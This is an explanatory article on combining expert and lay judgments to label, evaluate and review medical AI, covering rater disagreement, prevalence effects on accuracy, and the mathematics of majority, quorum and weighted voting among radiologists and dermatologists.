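# Combining expert and lay judgments to oversee AI in high-stakes medicine

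## How human judgment is used to oversee medical AI

Human oversight of medical AI means using people's judgments to train a system, test it, and check its decisions once it is used on real patients. Those people often disagree. Suppose three dermatologists look at the same magnified photograph of a skin lesion. Two call it a benign mole, and the third calls it melanoma, a skin cancer that can kill if doctors find it late. A developer who wants to train an AI on the photograph has to label it, and the choice of label affects what the system learns. The label could be "benign", because most of the doctors said so, "melanoma", because missing a melanoma is more harmful than a false alarm, or a record of the split itself.

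Even very experienced doctors disagree in this way. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years in the field, diagnosed 270 skin images. Every AI model in the study had classified 80 of these images correctly (the easy images) and the other 190 wrongly (the hard images). The doctors' agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. It was 0.456 on the easy images and 0.275 on the hard ones. A majority of the doctors recognised nine melanomas out of ten on the easy images, but only 31 of 58 on the hard ones, where they called 18 of the melanomas moles. The researchers had picked the hard images for their difficulty, so the miss rate is likely to be lower in an ordinary clinic.

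### Four uses of human judgment

The most familiar use is labelling, in which people attach answers to thousands of images and developers adjust a system until its outputs match those answers. *The problem with the 'truth'*, an article on diagnosing endometriosis, points out that a system trained on one radiologist's labels could replicate that radiologist's opinion in every case. Developers therefore often recruit several labellers and then have to reconcile their answers. In *AI-assisted assessment of bowel preparation from patient-generated images for pre-procedure triage*, a surgical resident, a senior surgeon and a medical graduate student separately graded 1,018 photographs. All three agreed on 480. A two-of-three vote settled another 536, so for over half the images the recorded grade differed from one labeller's.

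Systems that write text need a different kind of training, in which people rate or compare outputs, because a good reply to a patient's question can take many forms. Garcia, Sidulova and Badano (2025), in *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare*, describe the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers use people's assessments of a model's answers to train a second model, the reward model, which then guides further training of the first. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), the company works with more than 260 physicians, who have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses. Researchers turn the physicians' comments into rubrics, or lists of criteria for scoring an answer. In *ClinAlign* (2026), a language model drafted the rubrics to save doctors' time, and physicians then selected, corrected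 and extended them, which yielded 7,034 training examples.

Human judgment also often supplies the reference standard, the answer that testers treat as true when they score an AI or a doctor. Ideally this comes from a biopsy or from following the patient for years. Both are expensive, and *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists* explains that researchers often use expert opinion or a majority vote instead and call the result "ground truth". *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* reviews 44 studies of AI that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, either the reference standard was a reading of the same image the AI was given or the reviewers could not determine what it was. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) covers 131 studies of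 approved eye-imaging software, 29 of which compared the software with human performance and had no further reference standard. A high score in such a test shows that the AI agrees with clinicians, but the test cannot reveal disease that both miss.

Doubtful reference answers also make it harder to tell good raters from bad ones. If half of a panel calls a lesion benign and half calls it melanoma, a specialist and someone tossing a coin will each match half the panel. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues more generally that when certainty in the reference answers is low, a test may find no difference between an expert and a random labeller.

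Finally, people review the decisions of systems already in use. DERM, an AI made by Skin Analytics, reads close-up images of lesions that family doctors in the UK have referred urgently as possible cancer. Patients whose lesions it labels benign leave the urgent queue, and a dermatologist looks at the cases where it suspects cancer or pre-cancer. The health service can add a "second read", in which a professional checks the cases that DERM would discharge. At two hospital trusts, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's proposed discharges. NICE, the body that advises the health service in England on treatments and devices, allows DERM to be used for three years while the company gathers more evidence, with professional review for people with black or brown skin, on whom data are scarce (*Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, 2025). NICE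 last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

### Measuring accuracy when disease is rare

About 6% of these urgent skin referrals turn out to be cancer, according to NICE, so among 1,000 such patients, about 60 have cancer and 940 do not. The table compares a hypothetical AI, whose performance is close to that reported by the trusts for DERM, with a rule that clears every patient.

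| | 60 patients with cancer | 940 patients without cancer | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary AI | flags 57, misses 3 | clears 658, flags 282 | 71.5% | 82.5% |
| Clear everybody | flags 0, misses 60 | clears 940, flags 0 | 94.0% | 50.0% |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease, here 6%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the rater or rule correctly flags. The AI flags 57 out of 60, or 95%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the rater or rule correctly clears. The AI clears 658 out of 940, or 70%. The reference standard determines which column each patient belongs in, so an error there distorts every other figure.

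Plain accuracy, the share of all patients sorted correctly, ranks the useless rule far above the useful one. The formula in *Mind your prevalence!* explains why:

accuracy = sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)

At 6% prevalence, specificity accounts for 94% of the weight in overall accuracy and sensitivity for 6%, so a rule that finds no cancer can still be 94% accurate. Test sets with several diagnoses have the same problem. In the skin images used for *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation*, someone who answered "mole" every time would score 60.1%.

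Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging sensitivity and specificity with equal weight. The rule of clearing every patient then scores only 50%, the same as guessing. With more than two diagnoses, balanced accuracy averages the sensitivity for each.

Even a system with high balanced accuracy can raise mostly false alarms when a disease is rare. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, give the example of an approved algorithm that looks for blood clots in the lungs, with 94% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In a hospital where 3% of patients have a clot, 63% of its alerts would be false alarms. According to the guide, studies submitted for regulatory approval commonly have a prevalence of around 50%, at which few alerts would be false. The skin example has the same problem, since 282 of the 339 people the AI flags do not have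 cancer.

### Who the raters are

Research on pooled diagnosis draws on specialists, people with medical training who are not expert in the specific task, and lay people with no medical training. Researchers define these groups differently. *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making* (Radcliffe, Lyson and colleagues, 2019) counts medical students as "medical experts", while other studies class students, and even qualified doctors, as nonexperts. A result for "nonexperts" therefore means little unless the reader knows who they were, and most nonexpert crowds in this field include many medically trained people.

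Specialists can diagnose difficult cases. They can also judge whether an AI's mistake would change a patient's treatment, which Garcia and colleagues regard as a particular strength of expert evaluation. But specialists are expensive and in short supply. A DERM assessment costs £30, and a second read by the company's dermatologist adds £17. At £17 per reading, having 10,000 images read three times each would cost £510,000. The shortage may limit the use of specialists more than the cost does. The health service in England had 659 consultant dermatologists and 159 vacant full-time posts, according to a 2021 report cited by NICE.

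Medical students, nurses and doctors from other fields are easier to find than specialists. They know the anatomy and the vocabulary, and they can apply a written guideline, as the graduate student did when grading bowel photographs alongside the two surgeons. They mainly lack long exposure to unusual cases, which is a serious gap if the AI is meant to catch a rare cancer.

Lay raters are the cheapest to recruit in large numbers. Radcliffe and colleagues describe crowdsourcing as an economical and efficient way to process images and interpret text. They also distinguish spotting a visible abnormality from diagnosis in which a doctor combines symptoms, history and test results over time. Lay people have a plausible role in spotting abnormalities but very little in that kind of diagnosis. They can also report some things a specialist can only guess at, such as whether they understood an answer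 and what risks they are willing to run. The lay members of the NICE committee preferred a face-to-face examination and worried about AI working without professional review. They also expected that some people cleared by an AI alone would not trust the result and would return to their family doctor.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

A pathologist can check whether a lesion is a melanoma by examining the tissue after a surgeon removes it. Deciding whether a one-in-fifty chance of melanoma justifies removing a lesion is not a purely factual question, so examining the tissue can't settle it.

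A biopsy also depends on human judgment, so it doesn't always settle the diagnosis. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists with a median of 34 years' experience examined tissue from 792 suspicious lesions. All eight agreed on 424 of them, but on only 10 of the 73 non-invasive melanomas, the earliest stage. For 72 lesions, fewer than five pathologists agreed on any one diagnosis, so the most experienced pathologist decided. A biopsy is still much better evidence than a photograph, but the accepted diagnosis for an early melanoma may itself be the result of a vote. Many lesions never reach a pathologist. In one of the DERM studies, a single dermatologist's opinion was treated as the correct diagnosis for every lesion without a biopsy, which the NICE committee considered a possible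 source of bias.

Researchers can measure people's preferences on value questions numerically with discrete choice experiments, in which people choose between imaginary options that differ in their benefits and harms. In *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026) asked two samples of the UK public to weigh deaths prevented against false alarms, missed cancers and the discovery of cancers that would never have caused trouble. In an earlier experiment on bowel scans, *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, participants would on average accept 2,250 additional false alarms to find one more cancer, but only six to find one more polyp. A specialist knows more than a patient about what follows a missed cancer, which helps in judging how many false alarms are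 worth accepting to find one more cancer but doesn't settle the question.

The exchange rate between misses and false alarms determines when a careful rater should flag a case. If a miss is as bad as *k* false alarms, the rater should flag any case whose chance of disease is above 1/(1 + *k*). The threshold for flagging a possible cancer is therefore 50% when *k* is 1 and about 0.2% when *k* is 500.

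Two dermatologists might both think a lesion has a 10% chance of being melanoma and still write down different diagnoses, because one reports the most likely diagnosis and the other guards against missing a melanoma. Cino and colleagues suspect something similar in their data, where doctors leaned towards malignant diagnoses. This is reasonable because a missed melanoma is much more dangerous than a false alarm. The dissenting dermatologist at the start of this section may have seen something the others overlooked, or may have been more cautious. A developer cannot tell which from the label alone, and would do better to ask each rater for a probability and, separately, a recommended action.

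Second reads of DERM's decisions involve the same trade-off. In the table, the AI clears 661 people. Reviewers who overturn 40% to 50% of those decisions return between 264 and 330 people to the urgent queue. NICE cites an estimate that review raises sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, or roughly two more cancers among the 60. That means roughly 150 people are recalled for each additional cancer found, though this estimate combines figures from different evaluations. The ratio is far lower than 2,250, but each recall here takes up scarce dermatologists' time, so people with painful conditions such as psoriasis wait longer. Accuracy figures cannot determine whether finding the additional cancers justifies those longer waits.

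### Three questions and the evidence on them

Anyone who uses human judgments to oversee a medical AI has to decide which kinds of rater should supply them. If there are several raters, the overseer also needs to know when a pooled judgment, one verdict computed from independent judgments of the same case, will be more accurate than the best individual rater's. The hardest question is what to do when raters disagree about a rare but serious case, because a simple majority could outvote a dermatologist who saw melanoma.

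Mathematics can show how well pooling will work if raters have a given accuracy and a given tendency to make the same mistakes, but it cannot supply those two values. Reanalyses of recorded diagnoses can supply them by combining judgments that doctors made alone into simulated groups and checking the groups' verdicts against a reference standard. However, the doctors never worked together, and disease is often far more common in the recorded cases than in a clinic. Studies of nonexpert crowds test how far having more raters can make up for their lack of training, usually on a single visual task.

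Researchers need controlled experiments to find out why a crowd goes wrong, changing one thing, such as how rare the target is, and holding the rest constant. Breast screening provides evidence from real patients at real prevalence, and from long experience of settling disagreements between two readers, but many things vary at once. Labelled datasets let researchers trace how the choice of labellers affects the AI that learns from them. Studies in which doctors and lay people rate an AI's written answers measure how consistent the ratings are, but there is often no biopsy to confirm who was right.

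## When a pooled judgment beats its best member: the mathematics

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how often a jury reaches the correct verdict by majority vote. The same arithmetic applies to doctors reading a scan. It assumes that all the raters are equally accurate, that each is as likely to be right on one case as on another, and that one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Medical raters rarely meet these conditions, but the simple case still explains why pooling can work, and dropping the conditions one at a time shows where it stops working.

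### Three equally accurate raters

Let *p* be the chance that a rater gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question. A majority of three is right if all three raters are right, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two are. There are three ways to pick the one who is wrong, each with probability *p*²(1 − *p*), so

chance that the majority is right = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

The gain from pooling is the pooled accuracy minus *p*, the accuracy of one rater, which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1). The gain is positive when *p* is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. Adding more raters makes the gain or loss larger.

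| Each rater is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of nine is right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 26.7% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 73.3% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 90.1% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.9% |

Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) point out in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* that if raters are each right 80% of the time, thirteen are enough for a majority vote to be right more than 99% of the time. They also show that when every rater is right more often than not, a larger majority is more likely to be right than a smaller one. Three raters with 80% accuracy give the same answer on 52% of cases, and that answer is right 98.5% of the time. On the other 48% they split two to one, and the majority is right only 80% of the time, no better than one rater alone. A developer who records only the majority's answer can't tell these two kinds of cases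 apart.

For a medical test, Condorcet's formula has to be applied separately to patients with the disease and patients without it. A rater who clears 95% of healthy people but finds only 40% of cancers is right about most patients when cancer is rare. Yet a majority vote of three such raters finds 35.2% of cancers. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, use the formula to explain a real case in which individuals missed 51.1% of cancerous blood cells on average and groups of seven missed more.

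### Changing the number of votes needed

A majority vote among raters who each miss most cancers will also miss most cancers, but their combined votes may still contain enough information to find them. Take nine raters who each flag 40% of patients with cancer and 10% of healthy patients. A patient with cancer gets 3.6 flags on average and a healthy patient gets 0.9, so the number of flags helps distinguish the two groups. But a majority requires five flags, which most patients with cancer don't get.

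A quorum rule flags a patient when the share of raters saying "yes" reaches a chosen threshold, which need not be half. Wolf, Krause and colleagues explain that the threshold should lie between the raters' average sensitivity and their average false-alarm rate (*Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, 2015). In their main analysis, they set it halfway. For the nine raters above, the halfway point between 40% and 10% is 25%, so at least three must say "yes" to flag a patient.

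| Rule | Cancers found | Healthy patients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One rater alone | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| Five votes of nine (majority) | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Three votes of nine | 76.8% | 5.3% |
| Two votes of nine | 92.9% | 22.5% |

Suppose nine independent raters each say "yes" to 40% of patients with cancer and 10% of the rest. If three "yes" votes are needed to flag a patient, the pool finds almost twice as many cancers as one rater and raises about half as many false alarms. If only two are needed, the pool raises more than twice as many false alarms as one rater, even though two votes of nine (22%) is also between 10% and 40%. Every threshold in that range improves both figures only when the pool of independent raters is large, because the share of "yes" votes is then close to 40% for patients with cancer and 10% for the rest.

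The majority rule needs no information about the raters. The quorum rule needs an estimate of their average sensitivity and false-alarm rate, but it lets an overseer choose which error to reduce. Wolf and colleagues note that a lower threshold finds more disease but produces more false alarms, and a higher one does the reverse.

### Giving the expert more weight

Most pools that a developer could afford would mix a few experts with a larger number of nonexperts. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time, two nonexperts are each right 70% of the time, and all three have equal votes. The nonexperts correct a wrong expert when both of them are right, which happens in 0.10 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 4.9% of cases. They outvote a correct expert when both are wrong, which happens in 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 8.1% of cases. The pool is therefore right 86.8% of the time, less often than the expert alone.

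A weighted vote can avoid this loss. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct before anyone answers, a "yes" from the expert makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of "yes", since the expert is right nine times for every mistake. A "yes" from a nonexpert makes them 7 to 3. When the raters' errors are independent, the odds multiply. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each rater's vote should have the weight

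weight = log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

and the answer with the larger total wins. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, show that no other rule gives a better chance of the right answer under these conditions. A rater's weight depends only on that rater's own accuracy, so it stays the same whoever else joins the pool.

If each vote is weighted by the natural logarithm of the rater's odds of being right, an expert who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and two nonexperts who are each right 70% of the time have 0.85 each. The nonexperts' combined weight is 1.69, so they can never overrule the expert, and the pool is right 90% of the time. This is better than the 86.8% from an unweighted majority vote, but no better than the expert alone. The two nonexperts would improve on the expert only if each were right more than 75%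 of the time. At 75%, each has odds of 3 to 1, and their combined odds of 9 to 1 only equal the expert's.

A third nonexpert brings the nonexperts' combined weight to 2.54, enough to overrule the expert if all three agree. They correct a mistaken expert in 0.10 × 0.70³ = 3.43% of cases and overrule a correct one in 0.90 × 0.30³ = 2.43%. The pool's accuracy rises to 91.0%, one percentage point above the expert's.

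Nonexperts are more useful when there are two experts who can disagree. Shapley and Grofman give the example of two raters who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, but the weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. Under the weighted vote, the two experts decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't.

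A small change in another rater's accuracy can determine whether the best rater should decide alone. If three raters are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, the best rule is to follow only the third. If the first rater improves to 65%, a simple majority becomes the best rule and is right 71.9% of the time. The choice depends on how much more accurate the best rater is than the rest. The Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses* summarises a reanalysis of breast and skin cancer diagnoses that showed the same pattern, with groups beating their best doctor only when the members were similarly accurate.

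### Errors that raters share

The pool's 91.0% accuracy depends on the three nonexperts making their mistakes independently. If they always give the same answer, perhaps because they learned from the same short tutorial, the weights count one opinion three times. The nonexperts then overrule the expert whenever they disagree with the expert's answer, and the pool's accuracy falls to 70%.

Far less overlap is enough to cancel the benefit. If the nonexperts share a single verdict on a fraction *c* of cases and judge independently on the rest, the pool's accuracy is 0.91(1 − *c*) + 0.70*c*. This equals the expert's 90% when *c* is about 0.048, so if they share a verdict on more than about one case in twenty, the pool is less accurate than the expert alone. Shapley and Grofman suggest treating raters whose errors are correlated as a bloc with a single vote, weighted by the bloc's accuracy. The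 three identical nonexperts would then have a combined weight of 0.85, and the expert would decide.

Raters' errors may not be independent even if the raters never influence each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that common causes, such as shared evidence, concepts or working conditions, can lead people to make the same mistakes. Three dermatologists looking at the same blurred photograph may all miss the same detail, and if they trained from the same textbooks, they may also share a mistaken rule about which moles are harmless.

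The accuracy of a majority vote depends on how the raters' errors overlap, as well as how much. The next table shows the accuracy for three raters when each is wrong on exactly 30% of cases.

| How the errors fall | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Never two on the same case | 100% |
| Independently | 78.4% |
| Always all three on the same case | 70% |
| Always exactly two on the same case | 55% |

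In the last row, each pair of raters errs together on a different 15% of cases, so the majority is wrong on 45%, and any one rater would do better alone. The first row is the best arrangement because whenever one rater is wrong, the other two are right.

Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, reach a similar conclusion for raters who give numbers, such as a percentage chance of cancer. They call a crowd wise if a weighted average of its members' estimates has a smaller expected squared error than the estimate of one member picked at random, possibly with skilled members more likely to be picked. The wisest crowd has members whose estimates are as negatively correlated as possible, so that when one is too high another tends to be too low. Adding a less skilled rater can therefore help if that rater errs in a different way from the others. A follow-up, *The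 Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds*, found that in large groups diversity trades off linearly against accuracy.

Davis-Stober and colleagues also found that a weighted average almost always beats picking the best member, even when members are biased, unless the best member can be identified for certain, as in the example of an expert known to be right 90% of the time. A crowd can be wise in this sense without being accurate. When they reanalysed an experiment on sports betting, the crowd's predictions were biased and not especially good, but still better than the individuals'. An overseer of medical AI needs to know both how a pool compares with its members and whether it is good enough to use.

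Positive correlation also limits what a larger crowd can add. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives a formula for how many independent experts would provide as much information as *J* experts whose errors have correlation *ρ*:

equivalent number = *J*/[1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*]

When their errors have a correlation of 0.2, nine experts are about as informative as 3.5 independent ones, and a group of any size is at most as informative as five. The formula applies to numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide for votes. In a majority vote, nine independent nonexperts who are each 70% accurate match an expert who is 90% accurate, while five reach only 83.7%. If the nonexperts' errors had a correlation of 0.2, adding hundreds more might never be enough to match the expert.

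Condorcet's assumption that all cases are equally difficult fails for a related reason. Suppose 80% of lesions look like what they are, and each rater is right about 80% of them. The other 20% are misleading, and each rater is right about only 20% of them. Each rater is then right about 68% of all lesions. At that accuracy, Condorcet's formula predicts that a large crowd will be almost perfect. But three raters reach 73.8%, nine reach 78.8%, and no number of raters gets past 80%, because a large crowd is almost always wrong about the misleading lesions. The melanomas that most of the dermatologists took for moles in the study by Cino and colleagues may be misleading in this way.

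Dietrich (2008) argues that no single interpretation of the probabilities justifies both of the conditions in Condorcet's theorem, that raters are competent and that they are independent. Averaged over all lesions, the raters in the example are competent, but their errors are correlated because the same lesions tend to mislead all of them. On misleading lesions alone, their errors are independent, but each rater is wrong four times out of five. The second description applies to a rare cancer that resembles a harmless mole, so adding more raters with the same training would make the majority more likely to miss it.

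### Choosing a small, accurate crowd

Adding weaker raters can make a pool more or less accurate, depending on how much weaker they are. A majority of three raters at 80% accuracy is right 89.6% of the time. Adding two raters at 70% raises this to 90.8%, while adding two at 60% lowers it to 86.9%. A developer choosing between a few good raters and a larger, mixed pool therefore needs to know how accurate the candidates are.

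Small errors in the estimates of the raters' accuracy can erase the pool's advantage. In the pool of one expert and three nonexperts, the gain of one percentage point disappears if the nonexperts' true accuracy is 67.5% instead of 70%. At 60%, the pool is right only 86.4% of the time. A test of 100 cases measures a rater's accuracy with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, which is too imprecise to reliably distinguish 67.5% from 70%. Sensitivity is even harder to measure, because only patients with the disease count. At a prevalence of 1%, a developer would need about 10,000 ordinary cases to test a rater on 100 cancers.

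Often there is no reliable answer key at all. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, propose selecting the raters who agree most often with the others. Two raters agree on a yes-or-no question when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent and their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance of agreement is

*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

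A rater with 90% accuracy will agree with a colleague who is right 80% of the time on 74% of cases, while a rater with 70% accuracy will agree with that colleague on 62%. Agreement therefore ranks raters correctly as long as the people they are compared with are right more often than not. Grofman and colleagues proved a similar theorem in 1983, which they described as a way to correct a true-false exam without an answer key.

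The method worked on real diagnoses, even though the doctors' errors were moderately correlated. Kurvers and colleagues found that radiologists and dermatologists who agreed more with their peers were also more accurate, with rank correlations of 0.56 and 0.83. The link held for "kind" cases, where most raters were right, but not for "wicked" ones, where most were wrong and a doctor who recognised the disease therefore disagreed with most of the others.

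When a disease is rare, agreement with a comparison rater can also rank someone who clears every patient above an expert, as plain accuracy can. Suppose 1% of patients have cancer, and the comparison rater finds 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. An expert who finds 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 2% of healthy people will agree with the comparison rater on 88.3% of patients. Someone who clears every patient without looking will agree on 89.3%. A developer selecting raters for a screening task would do better to give them a test set with many confirmed cancers and score sensitivity and specificity separately.

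### One "yes" against two "no" votes

Suppose three readers independently examine scans from 10,000 people, of whom 100 have cancer. Each reader flags 80% of the people with cancer and 10% of those without it. About 10 people with cancer and 2,406 without it will get exactly one flag, so a person with one flag has about a 0.4% chance of cancer, lower than the 1% chance before anyone looked. About 38 people with cancer and 267 without it will get exactly two flags, so a person with two has about a 12.6% chance.

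The calculation is easier in odds when the readers differ. A "yes" multiplies the odds of cancer by sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 0.8/0.1 = 8 for these readers. A "no" multiplies them by the miss rate divided by specificity, which is 0.2/0.9 = 0.22. At 1% prevalence the odds start at 1 to 99, and one "yes" and two "no" votes multiply them by 8 × 0.22 × 0.22, or about 0.4.

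Now suppose the lone "yes" comes from an expert who flags 90% of people with cancer and only 2% of people without it. The expert's "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.02 = 45. Even after two ordinary readers have said "no", the chance of cancer is about 2.2%, more than five times as high as when the lone "yes" comes from an ordinary reader.

Any of these figures justifies further tests if it exceeds the action threshold of 1/(1 + *k*), where a miss is as bad as *k* false alarms. The last column of the table gives the *k* above which flagging is worthwhile.

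| Votes | Chance of cancer | Flag if a miss is worse than |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary reader "yes", two "no" | 0.4% | about 250 false alarms |
| Expert "yes", two ordinary readers "no" | 2.2% | about 45 false alarms |
| Expert "no", two ordinary readers "yes" | 6.2% | about 15 false alarms |
| Two ordinary readers "yes", one "no" | 12.6% | about 7 false alarms |

If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the threshold is 4.8%, and even the expert's lone "yes" is not enough to justify further tests. At 100 false alarms, the threshold is about 1%, so a lone "yes" should lead to further tests only if it comes from the expert. At 500, the threshold is 0.2%, and any lone "yes" is enough. The participants in the bowel-scan experiment, who would accept 2,250 extra false alarms to find one more cancer, would want every lone "yes" followed up.

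Among the 10,000 people, three ordinary readers find about 90 of the 100 cancers and raise 277 false alarms if two votes are needed. If one vote is enough, they find about 99 cancers and raise 2,683 false alarms. Each additional cancer found therefore comes with about 250 more false alarms, the figure in the table's first row.

So majority rule is not necessarily the best rule when a disease is rare and serious. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984) shows that the best voting rule depends on both the advisers' competence and the decision maker's preferences. It may be a simple majority, the expert alone, a weighted vote, or a vote with a threshold that favours one answer. For a medical pool, the weights come from the readers' sensitivities and false-alarm rates, and the threshold comes from the prevalence and *k*. Changing *k* therefore moves the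 threshold without changing the weight of any reader's vote.

The table also depends on knowing each reader's error rates. If the expert's false-alarm rate is 5% instead of 2%, the lone "yes" implies a 0.9% chance of cancer, just short of the threshold when *k* is 100. Readers also differ in how readily they say "yes". *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2021) found such differences among professionals in cancer diagnosis and other fields. A lone "yes" from a cautious reader who flags 95% of cancers but also 30% of healthy people implies only a 0.16% chance, less than half the figure for an ordinary reader. An overseer who sees three votes without knowing who cast them can't tell these situations apart.

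A lone "yes" should count for more when the other readers' errors are correlated. Suppose the two readers who said "no" always give the same answer, so their two votes contain no more information than one. Then the chance of cancer after an ordinary reader's lone "yes" is 1.8% instead of 0.4%, and after an expert's, 9.2% instead of 2.2%. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, an overseer who wrongly assumes the two "no" votes are independent will dismiss the ordinary reader's "yes" when it should lead to further tests.

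## Pooling radiologists, dermatologists and other doctors

Researchers have mostly measured how much doctors gain from pooling by forming virtual groups, which exist only on paper.

### How virtual groups work

The method needs a set of cases that many doctors have diagnosed separately, with a biopsy or later follow-up to show who was right. A computer picks a few of the doctors at random, combines their diagnoses of each case using a rule such as majority vote, and scores the results. It repeats this with a few thousand random groups, and the average score shows how well a typical group of that size would do. If a rule needs tuning, as a quorum threshold does, the researchers tune it on half the cases and score it on the other half.

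A set of 101 doctors contains about 79 million groups of five, so researchers can compare many group sizes and rules without recruiting more doctors. But the groups share members, and they all judge the same patients. If only 27 of those patients have cancer, the results depend on those 27, however many groups the computer draws.

Virtual groups closely resemble data labelling for AI, since labellers usually work alone and software combines their answers. They are less like hospital practice, where doctors can talk to each other.

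### Five radiologists instead of one

Wolf and colleagues used 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms (breast X-rays) by 101 radiologists who read mammograms in ordinary US practice. In each reading, the radiologist decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. On average, a radiologist recalled 76.2% of the women with cancer and 33.6% of those without it.

The researchers then formed random groups of up to 15 radiologists and tuned the quorum rule for different goals. Groups of five could find more cancers at about the same false-alarm rate, or raise fewer false alarms while finding about as many cancers. The last row of the table shows what Condorcet's formula predicts for a majority of five average radiologists with independent errors.

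| | Cancers found | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 76.2% | 33.6% |
| Five, tuned to find more cancers | 86.1% | about 33.6% |
| Five, tuned to cut false alarms | about 76.2% | 22.6% |
| Majority of five, if errors were independent | 90.9% | 21.4% |

Five independent radiologists would have achieved both improvements at once and found more cancers. One radiologist has a balanced accuracy of 71.3%, the real groups of five reach about 76% or 77%, and independent groups of five would reach 84.7%. The real groups achieved only about two-fifths of the gain that independence would bring. Radiologists tend to misread the same mammograms because some tumours barely show on an X-ray and some harmless tissue looks like a tumour.

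The gain is still large enough to matter. If these rates held among 10,000 women of whom 100 had cancer, a group of five could either find about 10 more cancers than one radiologist or recall about 1,090 fewer healthy women. Finding more cancers is the better option if a missed cancer is worse than about 110 false alarms. Otherwise, recalling fewer healthy women is better.

Most of the improvement came from the first few readers, and adding more than nine made little difference. Weighting the votes by each radiologist's past accuracy gave slightly better overall accuracy than the plain quorum rule, which did better than the majority rule. But the majority rule found more cancers than either, because Wolf and colleagues had set the quorum at 54.9%, halfway between 76.2% and 33.6%, which is a little stricter than a majority. An overseer who copied that setting for a cancer test would gain overall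 accuracy but miss some cancers that a majority vote would have found.

Dermatologists' errors overlapped differently. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Combining Dermatologists’ Opinions Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Skin Cancer* describes a 2015 reanalysis in which Kurvers and colleagues pooled doctors' diagnoses of skin lesions. In one of its two datasets, 40 experienced dermatologists each judged 108 magnified images. On average, a single dermatologist found 83% of the melanomas and raised false alarms on 17% of the other lesions. Groups of three found 91% and raised false alarms on 14%. If their errors had been independent, groups of three would have found 92% and raised false alarms on only 8%. Pooling therefore achieved nearly all of the improvement in detection expected from independent errors but only about a third of the reduction in false alarms, apparently because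 dermatologists missed different melanomas but suspected the same harmless moles.

Pooling also helps when images are read for conditions other than cancer. In *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018) found that pooling made chiropractors and radiologists more accurate at spotting abnormalities in the lower spine. Their data came from 13 people who each read 300 X-rays and 14 who each read 100 MRI scans.

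### When the best doctor should decide alone

The title of the 2015 mammography paper ends with "The Collective Outperforms the Best Radiologist". A year later, some of the same researchers published the reanalysis of breast and skin cancer diagnoses. They found that a group outperformed its best member only when its members were similarly accurate, and did worse when their accuracy varied too much. According to the Max Planck Society, the reanalysis covered more than 20,000 diagnoses by more than 140 doctors, and the pattern held for groups of different sizes, whether the best member was outstanding or only fairly good.

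Both findings can be correct because the first is an average over randomly chosen groups. As a hypothetical example, ten groups each have three doctors who make independent errors. In eight of the groups, every member is right 75% of the time, so a majority vote is right 84.4% of the time. In the other two groups, the members are right 90%, 65% and 60% of the time, and a majority vote is right 81.3% of the time. Across all ten groups, the vote averages 83.8% and the best member averages 78%, even though two of the groups would have done better to follow their best doctor.

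Most random groups of radiologists appear to have members of similar accuracy. In the same mammography study, the sensitivities of two randomly chosen radiologists differed by 13 percentage points on average. Larger groups are more likely to include an outstanding reader, but they also have more members to correct that reader's mistakes, and Wolf and colleagues found that the group still outperformed its best reader.

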